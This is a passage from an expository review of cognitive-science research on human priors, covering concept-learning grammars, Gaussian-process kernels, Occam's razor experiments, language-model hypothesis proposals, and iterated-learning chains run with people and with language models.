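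The dependence on vocabulary, which made green and grue so hard to separate, is useful here because it lets researchers test which vocabulary people have. If people find "red or square" easier to learn than "red xor square", "xor" is probably not one of their basic words. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, applied this idea on a large scale. They taught 1,596 people the made-up word "wudsy", which had one of 108 meanings, from "blue" to "exactly one other element is blue". Participants looked at 25 small sets of shapes, judged which shapes in each set were wudsy, and saw the right answers before moving on. The researchers fitted each grammar to the answers for one sequence of sets and tested it on another sequence. For the concepts that need only simple logic, the results included these:

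| Model of the learner | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | 88% |
| and, or, not | 87% |
| "not both" as the only connective | 84% |
| First grammar, with no preference for short rules | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, with no rules | 55% |

The preference for short rules clearly helps to predict people's answers. The choice of connectives matters less, since the four best grammars fitted about equally well. Adding "if and only if" helped mostly with "xor" concepts, which are its negation, so people may have a basic connective like it. The fits also depend on how the model let old examples fade from memory and treated nearly half the labels as noise.

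### Structures and what to expect of them

People also have expectations about how a whole domain fits together. They tend to arrange animals in a tree and colours in a ring. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Tenenbaum published a prior over such arrangements. Their model first picks a form F, such as a tree, chain, ring or grid, and then a particular structure S of that form. Given data D about the objects, the model looks for the form and structure with the highest posterior:

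P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

Each form has its own rule for growing a graph. All the objects start in one group, and the rule repeatedly splits a group in two and connects the halves to each other and to their neighbours. For example, the rule for chains keeps the groups in a line, and the rule for rings keeps them in a loop. P(S | F) is lower for structures with more groups, and P(D | S) is high when neighbours in the graph have similar features.

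The model favours a restrictive form over a flexible one when both fit the data equally well. For example, four objects, each in a group of its own, can form 12 different chains. They can form 15 grids, because each chain is also a grid with a single row and there are 3 two-by-two grids. If all the structures of a form are equally probable, a particular chain has a probability of 1/12 under "chain" and 1/15 under "grid". Data that fit that chain therefore favour "chain", although a grid could explain them just as well.

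The model found a tree for animals, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court justices, separate cliques for friendships among prisoners, and a ranking for power among monkeys. Most people would expect these forms. But *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2018) objects that the model considers only a few forms, all of which its designers supplied in advance. The paper's own model replaces the list with a general preference for few connections, which allows structures with no familiar name.

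A prior can also contain uncertainty about what kinds of hypothesis to expect, and experience can settle it. *Lecture 11*, from a course in computational cognitive science, explains this with bags of coloured balls. Someone who has opened several bags and found each to be all one colour will draw a single blue ball from a new bag and expect the rest to be blue. This person has learned about bags in general, which psychologists call an overhypothesis. In the model, a number α describes how mixed the bags tend to be. With three equally common colours, the chance that the second ball matches the first is

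(α/3 + 1) / (α + 1)

This is 94% if α is 0.1 and 44% if α is 5. If the modeller gives α its own prior instead of fixing it in advance, the learner can work out its value from the first few bags.

Toddlers seem to do something similar with words. At about two, they start to expect a new name for a solid object to cover other things of the same shape. In one study, 17-month-olds developed this shape bias early after eight weeks of learning names for four artificial categories. Adults can also learn arbitrary overhypotheses, but not as well as the model does. In a follow-up experiment, they had to learn two kinds of category, each organised by different features, while relying on their memory of the items. They failed in all six versions, even when the instructions explained what to look for and compared the kinds to cutlery and shampoo. A hierarchical prior describes what an ideal learner could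 infer, but a person with limited memory may infer much less.

### Curves and kernels

When an explanation relates one quantity to another, such as a plant's height to its age, it can take the form of a curve. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves. It gives the curve's values at any set of points a joint bell-curve distribution. A modeller specifies it with an average curve and a kernel, k(x, x′), which says how closely the values at x and x′ vary together. One standard kernel is

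k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ controls how fast the connection fades with distance, so a larger ℓ favours smoother curves. Suppose the average curve is zero everywhere and the only observation is a value of 1 at x = 0. The prediction for x = 1 is 0.61 if ℓ is 1 and 0.95 if ℓ is 3. The remaining variance is 0.63 if ℓ is 1 and 0.11 if ℓ is 3, so a learner who expects smoother curves predicts more confidently from the same point.

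People find smooth curves easier to predict. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, showed 47 people scatter plots and asked how well they could predict a new point. Their ratings rose with smoothness (average correlation 0.36) and fell with noise (−0.24), while the number of points hardly mattered. But the prediction error calculated from the theory correlated only −0.34 with the ratings. One possible reason is that the participants' kernel differed from the one the researchers assumed.

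Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, estimated the kernel from people's answers instead of assuming one. They showed many people the same part of a curve, asked each to continue it, and treated the continuations as random draws from a single posterior. If people who draw the curve high at one point also tend to draw it high at another, the kernel must correlate the two points. The researchers first tested the method on simulated answers from a known kernel. One continuation was not enough to recover the correlations between distant points, but with twenty the estimate came close to the true kernel.

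Some human answers differed sharply from those of standard kernels. Forty people extrapolated a sawtooth pattern and a step pattern, which are difficult for Gaussian processes because they contain sudden jumps. Many people continued the teeth or the steps, and so did curves sampled from the kernels estimated from their answers. The predictions of a flexible standard kernel fitted to the sawtooth soon returned to the average. The human kernels do not represent all the participants, though, because the researchers sorted the answers into clusters and, for the steps, used response time and how much the curve varied to separate answers that "appeared reasonable" from the rest. They also acknowledge that people have different biases, so a single shared prior is a simplification.

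### Whether people choose what the theory calls simple

Simplicity can enter these calculations in two ways. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys added it explicitly by giving simpler laws a higher prior. *It's all in your head* (2026) contrasts this with an automatic penalty, which comes from averaging a model's likelihood over all its possible settings instead of using the best one. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. A flexible model may fit the data very well at some settings, but it fits badly at many others, which lower the average.

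Suppose ten seeds have fallen from a flower, scattering around it with a standard deviation of one metre. The flower stood either at a marked spot or somewhere along a fence one metre long. The average position of the seeds is half a metre from the spot and half a metre from the middle of the fence, which is the closest point on the fence. The middle of the fence therefore explains the seeds exactly as well as the spot does. But the likelihood averaged over the whole fence is lower, so if the spot and the fence were equally probable at the start, the spot is now about 1.4 times as probable as the fence.

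Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, gave 202 people a task of this kind. On each trial, a participant saw ten dots and two shapes and judged which shape the dots probably came from. Each of four groups saw a different pair of shapes, designed to isolate one kind of complexity. The researchers measured how heavily participants counted complexity against a shape. On their scale, an ideal Bayesian scores 1 and someone who always picks the closer shape scores 0.

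People scored above zero on all four, so the theory predicted the direction of their preferences in every case. It predicted the strength only when the complexity had to do with the edges of a shape, where people scored 1.12, close to the ideal. They scored 4.66 when one shape had more dimensions than the other, as a line has more than a point, and 2.21 when the shapes differed in how they curved near the best-fitting point. They scored only 0.23 when one shape covered a larger range of possibilities.

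Participants had little chance to learn these preferences during the task. They got feedback only after each block of 100 trials, and an ideal Bayesian would have scored only about one percentage point higher than someone who always picked the closer shape. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *How Occam’s Razor Guides Human Inference*, people kept their bias even in tasks where it could lower their scores, while artificial learners did not. This suggests that people bring the prior to the task. It may not extend far beyond the task, however. A reviewer whose comments appear with *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making* asked whether the results were specific to the four pairs of shapes.

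Wilson and colleagues also compared people's choices with the marginal likelihood. They showed participants five points and seven curves that fitted them, from very smooth to very wiggly, and collected 200 rankings across four sets of points. The curve with the highest marginal likelihood also got the most first-place votes, at 37%. The true curve and two smoother ones got between 15% and 18% each, and the three wigglier curves got few, so people were more tolerant of curves that were too smooth. People also tend to prefer explanations with too few causes.

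Even an exact measure of simplicity would not capture the whole human prior. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) treats simplicity as one term in the log prior, added to others. Counting symbols or dimensions does not capture, for instance, that people expect diseases to cause symptoms and not the reverse, or that they reject some causal links at once as implausible.

### Training a network on samples from a written prior

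Exact calculation with these priors is often slow, and a grammar for logical rules does not fit easily into the same system as a kernel for curves. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, propose writing all such models as programs that make random choices. A program of this kind can generate examples, and a neural network can learn the prior from them:

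1. Draw an explanation from the prior.
2. Use it to generate some data.
3. Show the network part of the data and train it to predict the rest.
4. Repeat with a new explanation each time.

In the Number Game, averaging over three rules after the single example 16 gave a 22% chance that the program accepts 10. If games are generated from the same prior, the program accepts 10 in 22% of the games whose first example is 16. A network given only that example therefore does best, on average, by assigning 10 a probability of 22%, and it can learn to give this Bayesian answer without calculating a posterior.

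In work published in 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths applied this approach to language learning. They wrote a prior over artificial languages, built from basic operations such as repetition and recursion, and trained a network on many languages drawn from that prior until the network could learn a new one quickly. It then learned artificial languages from few examples, much as a Bayesian model does, and could still learn from a large body of English text like an ordinary network.

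Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a network entirely on samples from a written prior. Each training sequence came from a newly generated random system with a few dozen connected parts, whose changing states determined the next byte. Training used 150 billion bytes and no real text. The researchers then stopped updating the network's parameters and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte, no better than guessing. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It also compressed source code, music and DNA better than two standard compression programs.

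Like the compression method mentioned earlier, the network found no pattern in the binary digits of pi, and after a million digits it still needed a full bit to encode each one. The researchers designed the prior it had learned and chose the final settings by how well the trained network did on natural language, so the prior was not a human one in any direct sense. Training on samples transfers whatever prior the designer has written, including any mistakes in it.

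### Concepts outside the vocabulary

If a grammar cannot express a concept, the concept's prior is zero and no amount of data can raise its probability. A grammar that combines features of a single object with "and", "or" and "not" cannot express "tallest", because that requires comparing the object with every other. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore tested grammars with words like "every" and "exists". Grammars that apply these words to objects but not to properties fitted people's answers best. Piantadosi and colleagues also caution that many everyday concepts, especially those of natural kinds, may not be rules.

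A general programming language would avoid the zeros, since it can express any computable concept. But a program that picks out dogs from photographs would be extremely long when written in terms of individual pixels, so its prior would be negligible. The designer could add "dog" as a basic word, but this would change the ranking of every other concept, as adding "xor" did. A designer also can't add a word for a concept nobody has thought of.

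Some researchers use English sentences as hypotheses, which gives the learner a far larger vocabulary. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let a system develop its own basic operations. The system is given pairs of observations, such as an image before and after a change, and explains each pair with a short program, accepting a longer one only if it reduces the error enough. It can combine operations like "rotate" and "move left" into programs longer than any needed in training. But the operations start as symbols without meaning, and nothing requires them to match the ones people would use.

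### Goals and errors

A better vocabulary would not help with a problem that arises when the data are a person's behaviour and a machine has to work out what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described it in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. What people do depends on their goals and on how well they pursue them. Write R for a reward function, which scores actions or outcomes by how much the person wants them, and p for a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. An explanation is then a pair (p, R), and it fits the person's behaviour π if

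p(R) = π

Suppose that Dan says he wants to lose weight but eats cake every evening. At least four pairs fit:

- Dan wants to lose weight and has little self-control.
- Dan wants to do exactly what he does, and he succeeds perfectly.
- Dan wants nothing, and his behaviour is a set of reflexes.
- Dan wants the opposite of everything he does, and he always chooses the worst action by his own standards.

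The pairs can agree about what Dan will do in every possible situation, so watching him for longer cannot separate them. The choice depends on the prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for short descriptions is not enough. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something. From any pair that fits, a short fixed program can compute Dan's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so

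K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

From the behaviour, another short program can build the second pair on the list. It gives a score of 1 to whatever Dan does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that always picks the highest score. Therefore

K(second pair) ≤ K(π) + c′

Together, these imply that the second pair is at most c + c′ bits longer than any other pair that fits, including the simplest. Similar arguments apply to the third and fourth. The sensible explanation must also specify which of Dan's actions are mistakes, which his behaviour alone does not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible pair to be longer than the absurd ones. Even if the absurd pairs are excluded, every sensible pair has a mirror image that reverses all the scores in R and has the planner reverse them back. This mirror image produces the same behaviour, and its description is only slightly longer.

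In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the proof puts the absurd pairs close to the minimum length but does not show that the sensible pair is longer. He added that a similar argument applies to physics, which explains events by combining laws with initial conditions. One could write the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. His objection to the informal part of the argument is fair, but choosing between theories that make the same predictions matters little to physicists, while a machine that acts on Dan's supposed goals would treat him very differently under each pair. If the mirror image, in which Dan wants everything he tries to avoid, were ten bits longer than the sensible pair, it would still have about a thousandth of the sensible pair's weight, which is a lot for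 such an implausible hypothesis.

Others suggest looking at more than behaviour. Dan's brain presumably does not choose each action by looking it up in a list, so knowing how it works could rule out some of the pairs. Someone would still have to decide which processes in the brain count as wanting and which as error.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs more assumptions about people, such as that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored such assumptions in 2019. In one approach, the machine studies a person's errors on tasks where it is given the goal. In another, it starts by assuming that people are nearly rational. Dan's friends easily see the cake as a lapse because they share many expectations about what people want and how they fail. These expectations are part of the human prior, but a formula that only rewards short descriptions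 leaves them out.

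## Recovering the prior from what people do

Researchers can infer a prior from people's behaviour instead of writing one down. If a person's judgment combines a prior with the evidence, and the researchers chose the evidence, they can look for the prior that best accounts for the judgment. One method of recovering this revealed prior fits a formula to people's answers in a learning task. Another passes answers from learner to learner until they become samples from the prior.

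### Fitting a prior to ratings

To model the Number Game, Ellis used English sentences as the explanations. The procedure has six steps:

1. Codex, a language model trained on computer code, reads the example numbers and completes a description of the hidden rule. Repeating this gives a pool of candidates such as "powers of two".
2. Codex translates each sentence into a short program, which picks out the numbers from 1 to 100 that satisfy it.
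3. Each candidate gets a likelihood that depends on how many numbers satisfy it.
4. Each candidate gets a prior that depends on its wording.
5. The prediction for a new number is the total posterior weight of the candidates that include it.
6. An optimiser adjusts the prior until the predictions match people's ratings.

The likelihood is the size principle with an allowance for mistakes. If |Z| is the number of members of a rule Z, and ε is a small error rate, then an example x has the probability

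P(x | Z) = (1 − ε)/|Z| + ε/100 if x is a member of Z, and ε/100 otherwise

For the prior, a second network turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, φ(Z), which represent features of the sentence. Each feature has an adjustable weight, and θ is the list of weights:

P(Z) ∝ exp(θ · φ(Z))

The expression θ · φ(Z) means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Now write r for people's average rating of a number, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and p for the model's prediction. The optimiser looks for the θ that maximises the sum, over all the rated numbers, of

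r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)

Each of these terms is largest when p equals r.

A simplified case shows how ratings reveal a prior. Suppose a player has seen only the number 16 and Codex has proposed just two rules, "powers of two" (six members) and "numbers ending in 6" (ten members). With equal priors and no errors, the posterior of "powers of two" is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/10), or 62.5%. Only that rule includes 64, so the model predicts a rating of 62.5% for 64. In the real data, people who had seen 16 rated 64 at about 50%. To match that rating, the prior odds of "powers of two" to "numbers ending in 6" would have to be 3 to 5, which means lowering the score θ · φ(Z) of "powers of two" by 0.51 relative to the other rule.

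The real fit cannot set each rule's prior separately, because the same 384 weights apply to every sentence and have to work for every set of examples at once. Sharing the weights also lets the fitted prior score sentences that nobody has rated.

Ellis tested the model on ratings from eight people. With 50 to 100 proposals, the tuned prior predicted held-out ratings very closely. An untuned prior, which used the probability a small language model assigned to each sentence, did fairly well. The fit was much worse when the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English sentences, even with a tuned prior. It was also poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to guess the right one.

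Ellis then tested the approach on 112 logical concepts from the "wudsy" experiment. This time GPT-4 proposed 100 candidates after each set of shapes, and the likelihood gave less weight to older examples. The tuned model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. A grammar-based model fit people's answers slightly less well, although its designers had chosen its 28 basic words for these concepts and it took about a billion search steps. Tuning mattered more here than in the Number Game because the untuned prior was very sensitive to how a sentence was phrased.

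The model also reproduced some of people's mistakes. When the rule was that an object must be the largest of all and also blue, both people and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue object". When Ellis tuned the prior for correct answers, the model became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well.

Ellis also invented two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and taught them to 16 new participants. The model used the prior it had already learned to predict that people would need two sets of examples for the first concept and four for the second. The participants needed two and three. The grammar model could not learn either concept because no combination of its 28 words expresses them. A model whose hypotheses are written in English can express any concept that people can put into words, but Ellis leaves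 out concepts such as "dog" that depend on perception.

### Keeping a few hypotheses in mind

Ellis notes that people's answers probably contain effects of order and memory that the model does not capture. Order effects are a serious problem for explaining behaviour by a prior alone. When examples are independent, their joint likelihood is the product of their individual likelihoods, which is the same in any order, so the posterior is also the same, whatever the prior.

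People do not behave this way. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same seven numbers in one of two orders:

- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

When the 31 comes early, people settle on something like "numbers around 30" and stick with it even as the later numbers suggest multiples of three. When it comes late, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Fading memory cannot explain this, since it would make an early 31 count for less than a late one.

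To account for such effects, Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model that learns from one example at a time. Each hypothesis consists of an English description and a Python program. The model keeps a limited pool of hypotheses, and after every new example it does three things:

1. GPT-4 sees the current pool and proposes revised hypotheses that might fit the examples so far.
2. Each hypothesis gets a weight according to its prior and how well it fits all the examples.
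3. The model redraws the pool in proportion to these weights, so that good hypotheses multiply and poor ones disappear.

The early examples determine which hypotheses are in the pool when the later examples arrive, so order matters. The model reproduced the difference between the two sequences. In one version of the experiment, people also had to memorise three unrelated numbers, which made them cling more to their first idea. Cutting the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had the same effect.

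The largest test used 250 algorithms that turn one list of numbers into another. The best earlier system used a specially designed programming language and searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new model used only five proposals at a time but predicted far better which algorithms people would find hard. It also came closest to people's learning curves for 70 of the 100 easier algorithms. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because its proposals come from GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and the count of proposals doesn't include that training.

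Giving a model more computation can make it match people's judgments less well. In the game Zendo, a player tries to discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes and learning whether each one obeys it. After seven rounds, participants judged whether eight new arrangements obeyed the rule. As the researchers gave their model more computation, bringing it closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning, its match with these judgments first improved and then got worse.

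### Plausible ideas and ideas that come to mind

Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not fit their prior to people. For number concepts, it divides a hypothesis's weight by about 2.7 for each extra word, and the other tasks use similar penalties for length. Because the model resembles people even with such a crude prior, much of that resemblance must come from the hypotheses that GPT-4 proposes. The researchers describe the language model as a source of "certain human priors".

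This makes it hard to say what a fitted prior measures. Suppose that all the players in the earlier example find "powers of two" and "numbers ending in 6" equally plausible, but only half think of "numbers ending in 6". Those who think of both rules rate 64 at 62.5%, and the others rate it at 100%, so the average is about 81%. A researcher who assumes that everyone considered both rules will conclude that people find "powers of two" 2.6 times as plausible as the other rule, although no player has that opinion.

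The machine's own proposals cause a similar problem. In theory, a model can correct for a hypothesis that comes up too often by dividing its weight by the probability of proposing it:

weight of Z = P(Z) × P(D | Z) / q(Z | D)

Here q is the proposal distribution, which gives the probability of suggesting each candidate. Codex and GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities, so Ellis removed duplicates and weighted each remaining sentence by its prior and likelihood. This stops repeated suggestions from gaining extra weight, but a rule that the language model never suggests gets no weight. If people have such a rule in mind, the optimiser can only raise the priors of other rules that make similar predictions.

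Changing people's circumstances can help to separate what they find plausible from how they search and remember. Memorising three numbers probably does not change which rules a person finds plausible, so if it changes their answers, the cause is more likely to be search or memory. Researchers can also show people a rule they did not think of and ask how plausible it is. A player who missed "numbers ending in 6" might well accept it. For a machine that does its own searching, people's judgements of the explanations it finds matter more than which ones they would have thought of themselves.

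### Learning from the previous learner

The second method, iterated learning, resembles the game of telephone, where a message can change as players pass it on. Each person studies some data, forms a hypothesis, and produces new data for the next person to study. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that under certain conditions the hypotheses eventually become samples from the learners' shared prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

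A chain with two hypotheses, A and B, shows why. Each learner receives a message d, calculates the posterior, and chooses a hypothesis by drawing at random in proportion to it. The learner then uses that hypothesis to produce a message for the next person. If the previous learner held B, the chance that the next one chooses A is a sum over all possible messages:

P(B → A) = Σ P(A | d) × P(d | B)

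By Bayes' rule, P(A | d) equals P(d | A) × P(A) / P(d). Substituting this gives

P(B → A) = P(A) × K, where K = Σ P(d | A) × P(d | B) / P(d)

Swapping A and B leaves K unchanged, so the chance of moving the other way is

P(A → B) = P(B) × K

Now let x be the probability that the current learner holds A. It stays constant when moves from A to B are as likely as moves from B to A:

x × P(B) × K = (1 − x) × P(A) × K

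K cancels, which leaves x = P(A). The chain also approaches this value from any starting point, because the probability for the next learner is

x + K × (P(A) − x)

In each generation, x therefore moves a fraction K of the way towards the prior. It converges to the prior as long as K is greater than zero, meaning that at least one message is possible under both hypotheses. Otherwise, every learner would copy the previous one perfectly and x would never change.

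Suppose that the learners' prior for A is 80%, and that each learner sends a one-letter message that names their hypothesis correctly 90% of the time. K is then about 0.47. If the first learner holds B, the next chooses A with probability 37%. This rises to 57% and 68% for the two learners after that, and after ten generations it is within a fifth of a percentage point of 80%. The first learner's choice affects the next few people, but its influence fades because every learner applies the prior again.

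Griffiths and Kalish give a proof for any number of hypotheses. They point out that iterated learning with such learners is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate. A series of simple learning tasks can therefore draw samples from a prior that nobody can write down.

### Choosing the best hypothesis instead

The proof depends on learners drawing a hypothesis at random from their posterior. If they always choose the most probable one, the result can be very different. The table gives the long-run share of learners who hold A in two versions of the chain, both keeping the messages that are correct 90% of the time. In the first, every message is a letter that favours A or B. In the second, half the messages fit both hypotheses equally well and so carry no information.

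| Prior for A | Learners draw at random | Learners choose the best, all messages informative | Learners choose the best, half the messages informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With a prior of 60% or 80%, a message that favours B outweighs the preference for A, so learners believe whatever message they receive. Errors are then equally common in both directions, and the chain spends half its time at each hypothesis. When half the messages are uninformative, learners who receive one choose A, and a mild preference becomes a near-consensus. In both cases, the chain's results are the same for a prior of 60% as for one of 80%. At 95%, the prior outweighs any single message, so everyone chooses A.

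Psychologists have often found that people match their choices to probabilities instead of always picking the most likely option, which supports the assumption of random drawing. But if some people choose the best hypothesis, a chain may show which explanation they favour but misrepresent how strongly they favour it.

A chain also cannot separate the plausibility of a hypothesis Z from how readily it comes to mind, a(Z). Suppose that people choose a hypothesis in proportion to a(Z) × P(Z) × P(D | Z). They will then behave exactly like learners with a prior proportional to a(Z) × P(Z), and the chain will converge to that prior. Griffiths and Kalish accept a broad prior of this kind, one that includes everything that affects how easily a learner comes to entertain a hypothesis, such as limits on working memory.

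### Curves drawn by generations of students

Kalish and colleagues tested the prediction in 2007. A student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. After each attempt, the student saw the correct height. After 50 such trials, the student set the height for another 50 bars without feedback, and these answers became the training data for the next student. The experiment had 288 participants in 32 chains of nine.

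Some chains began with height increasing steadily with width, some with height decreasing steadily, some with a U-shaped curve, and some with random pairs of widths and heights. Of the 32 chains, 28 arrived at a straight line with height increasing with width. This usually took between one and four generations, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). Three others settled on a line with height decreasing, and one had not settled by the end.

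This is good evidence that people expect an increasing straight line when they have little other information. Other research supports this by showing that people learn such lines with the least training. But the results don't establish that people's prior for an increasing line is 28/32, or about 88%. There were only 32 chains, and nine generations may be too few for rare changes between hypotheses to appear. If learners chose the best hypothesis, the chains would also have exaggerated the preference.

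### Rhythm in 15 countries

Researchers can also feed a person's answers back to the same person. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) did this with rhythms in 39 groups across 15 countries. Participants heard a repeating cycle of three clicks with random gaps between them and tapped along. The computer then played their taps back as the next rhythm, and they tapped along again, five times in all. Because the task needs little explanation, the researchers could run it the same way with university students, drummers in Mali, and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people in Bolivia.

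In every group, the taps drifted towards rhythms in which the gaps form ratios of small whole numbers. All groups favoured three equal gaps (1:1:1) and two short gaps followed by one twice as long (1:1:2). The groups differed in how much weight they gave to other rhythms:

- The ratio 3:3:2 was strongest among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali. It featured in 46% of the excerpts that the researchers recorded from the dancers' repertoire.
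- The ratio 2:2:3 was strong among traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana, whose music uses it.
- Malian drummers favoured the complicated ratio 7:2:3, and some recognised it during the experiment as a popular dance called Maraka.

So the groups all tend to divide rhythms into a few simple categories, and experience seems to determine which categories matter most. Listening to music may be enough, since in South Korea, Japan and the United States, musicians trained in Western music gave much the same results as non-musicians. University students and online participants were more alike across countries than other groups from the same countries were, and they were also more like people in the United States. Psychologists mostly test these two groups, so their experiments may make the human prior look more uniform than it is.

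Tapping also depends on muscles, so clumsy movements might produce a pattern unrelated to expectations. Jacoby and colleagues think this effect is small, because American musicians tap much more precisely than non-musicians but show similar preferences. They add that the chain measures people's biases in reproducing a rhythm, wherever these come from. *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?* tries to derive the preference for simple ratios from general principles of perception, without assuming anything about ratios. If that works, people could behave as if they expected whole-number ratios without having that expectation built in.

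### Chains of people who disagree

Jacoby and colleagues could compare groups because they analysed each one separately. If people with different priors take part in the same chain, it generally does not converge to the average of their priors. In the example where messages are correct 90% of the time, suppose half the learners have a prior of 50% for B and the other half 99%. Their average prior for B is 74.5%, but learners in the chain end up choosing B about 85% of the time. The undecided learners, who would choose B half the time in a chain of their own, choose it 73% of the time in this one, because most of the messages they receive come from people who hold B.

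Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found the same effect in *When extremists win*, using a question about who would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired politicians, John Howard and the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. Asked directly, Australian students gave Turnbull a 47% chance and Shorten 35%. American participants spread their probabilities almost evenly, with 28% for Turnbull and 23% for Brown.

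Other participants first heard a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. About 60% of the Americans took the friend's advice, while the Australians mostly chose Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers used these answers to simulate chains in which each person's choice became the next person's advice. Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10 to 20% of the people in a mostly American chain were Australian. In a chain that was 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time, so their answers no longer showed what they had believed at the start.

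Even the all-American chain did not match what Americans said when asked directly. It produced Brown 42% of the time, compared with the 23% they had stated, so the revealed and stated priors differed on a question with only four possible answers. Navarro and colleagues suggest that some Americans recognised Brown's name from British politics.

Averaging over a mixed group is therefore risky, and people with strong opinions influence the result most. Running a separate chain for each person would avoid the problem, but it would require many answers from everyone, and people may remember their earlier ones. Otherwise, researchers have to decide in advance which people are similar enough to share a chain.

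### Chains run on language models

A language model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, and it starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers first used chains of this kind to explore the biases of older models, as in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022). Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). To find the model's prior for men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the answer, and asked again about a man of that age. Each experiment had 100 chains of 12 steps.

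The resulting priors looked like those from human experiments on lifespans, film revenues, baking times and the strength of causes. Zhu and Griffiths judged several of these similarities by eye, because only graphs of the human results were available to them. They also checked whether the prior for causes predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions. For causes that produce an effect, the prior's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, hardly better than the 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the difference was larger (0.79 against 0.72), but the prior's errors were slightly larger on average than those of the equal-likelihood prior.

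One of the apparent matches may not involve a prior. Researchers gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and had it predict the number of heads in the next hundred. They used its prediction to generate ten new flips, then repeated the process. Most of these chains ended close to all heads or all tails, as chains of people's predictions had in similar tasks. Taken literally, this would mean that under GPT-4's prior, most coins always land on the same side.

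In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a respondent has no prior and just repeats the proportion it has seen, so that 7 heads in 10 leads to a prediction of 70 in 100. The next ten flips then come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The number of heads drifts up or down by chance, and once it reaches 0 or 10 it stays there. Every chain eventually ends at 0 or 10, and the chance of ending at 10 equals the starting proportion of heads. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, which would give equal peaks at both ends even if GPT-4 had no prior about coins.

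The starting point provides a test, because a true prior should appear wherever the chain begins. Cui and Yu varied it for six models from 2024:

| Model | Coin flips |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Result depends on the starting point, as for a respondent without a prior |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Bell-shaped around 50% heads from any start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low proportions of heads from any start |
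| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads, because it avoids predicting none |
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoids predicting all heads, the reverse of GPT-4o |

On lifespans, each model's chains converged to much the same distribution from every starting point. So a model can draw on a prior for one question and copy the data for another. A result can also be independent of the starting point and still be misleading, as with GPT-4o, because a reluctance to answer "none" is very different from a belief that coins always land heads. The same checks apply to people. The chains in which students learned curves did fairly well on the first check, independence from the starting point, because most of them reached the same line from four different starting rules.

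### Whether a language model can stand in for people

If a language model had the same prior as people, nobody would need to run these experiments, and a machine could use the model to estimate how plausible people would find an explanation. There is some reason to hope for this, because language models learn from what people write, and people's expectations influence what they say and leave unsaid. Futrell and Mahowald compare the biases of large networks to the soft priors in Bayesian models of language learning, which make some hypotheses harder to learn without excluding them, but they say this does not mean current models share all of people's biases.

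Direct comparisons show clear differences between people and language models. GPT-4's own answers in the Number Game differed from the human ratings that Ellis was trying to predict, although no answer in that game is strictly correct. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that people switch between mathematical rules and simple closeness, such as "numbers around 20", while language models rely more on the rules. People also generalised from a single example, whereas the models needed more. A Bayesian model described people's behaviour better than the language models did.

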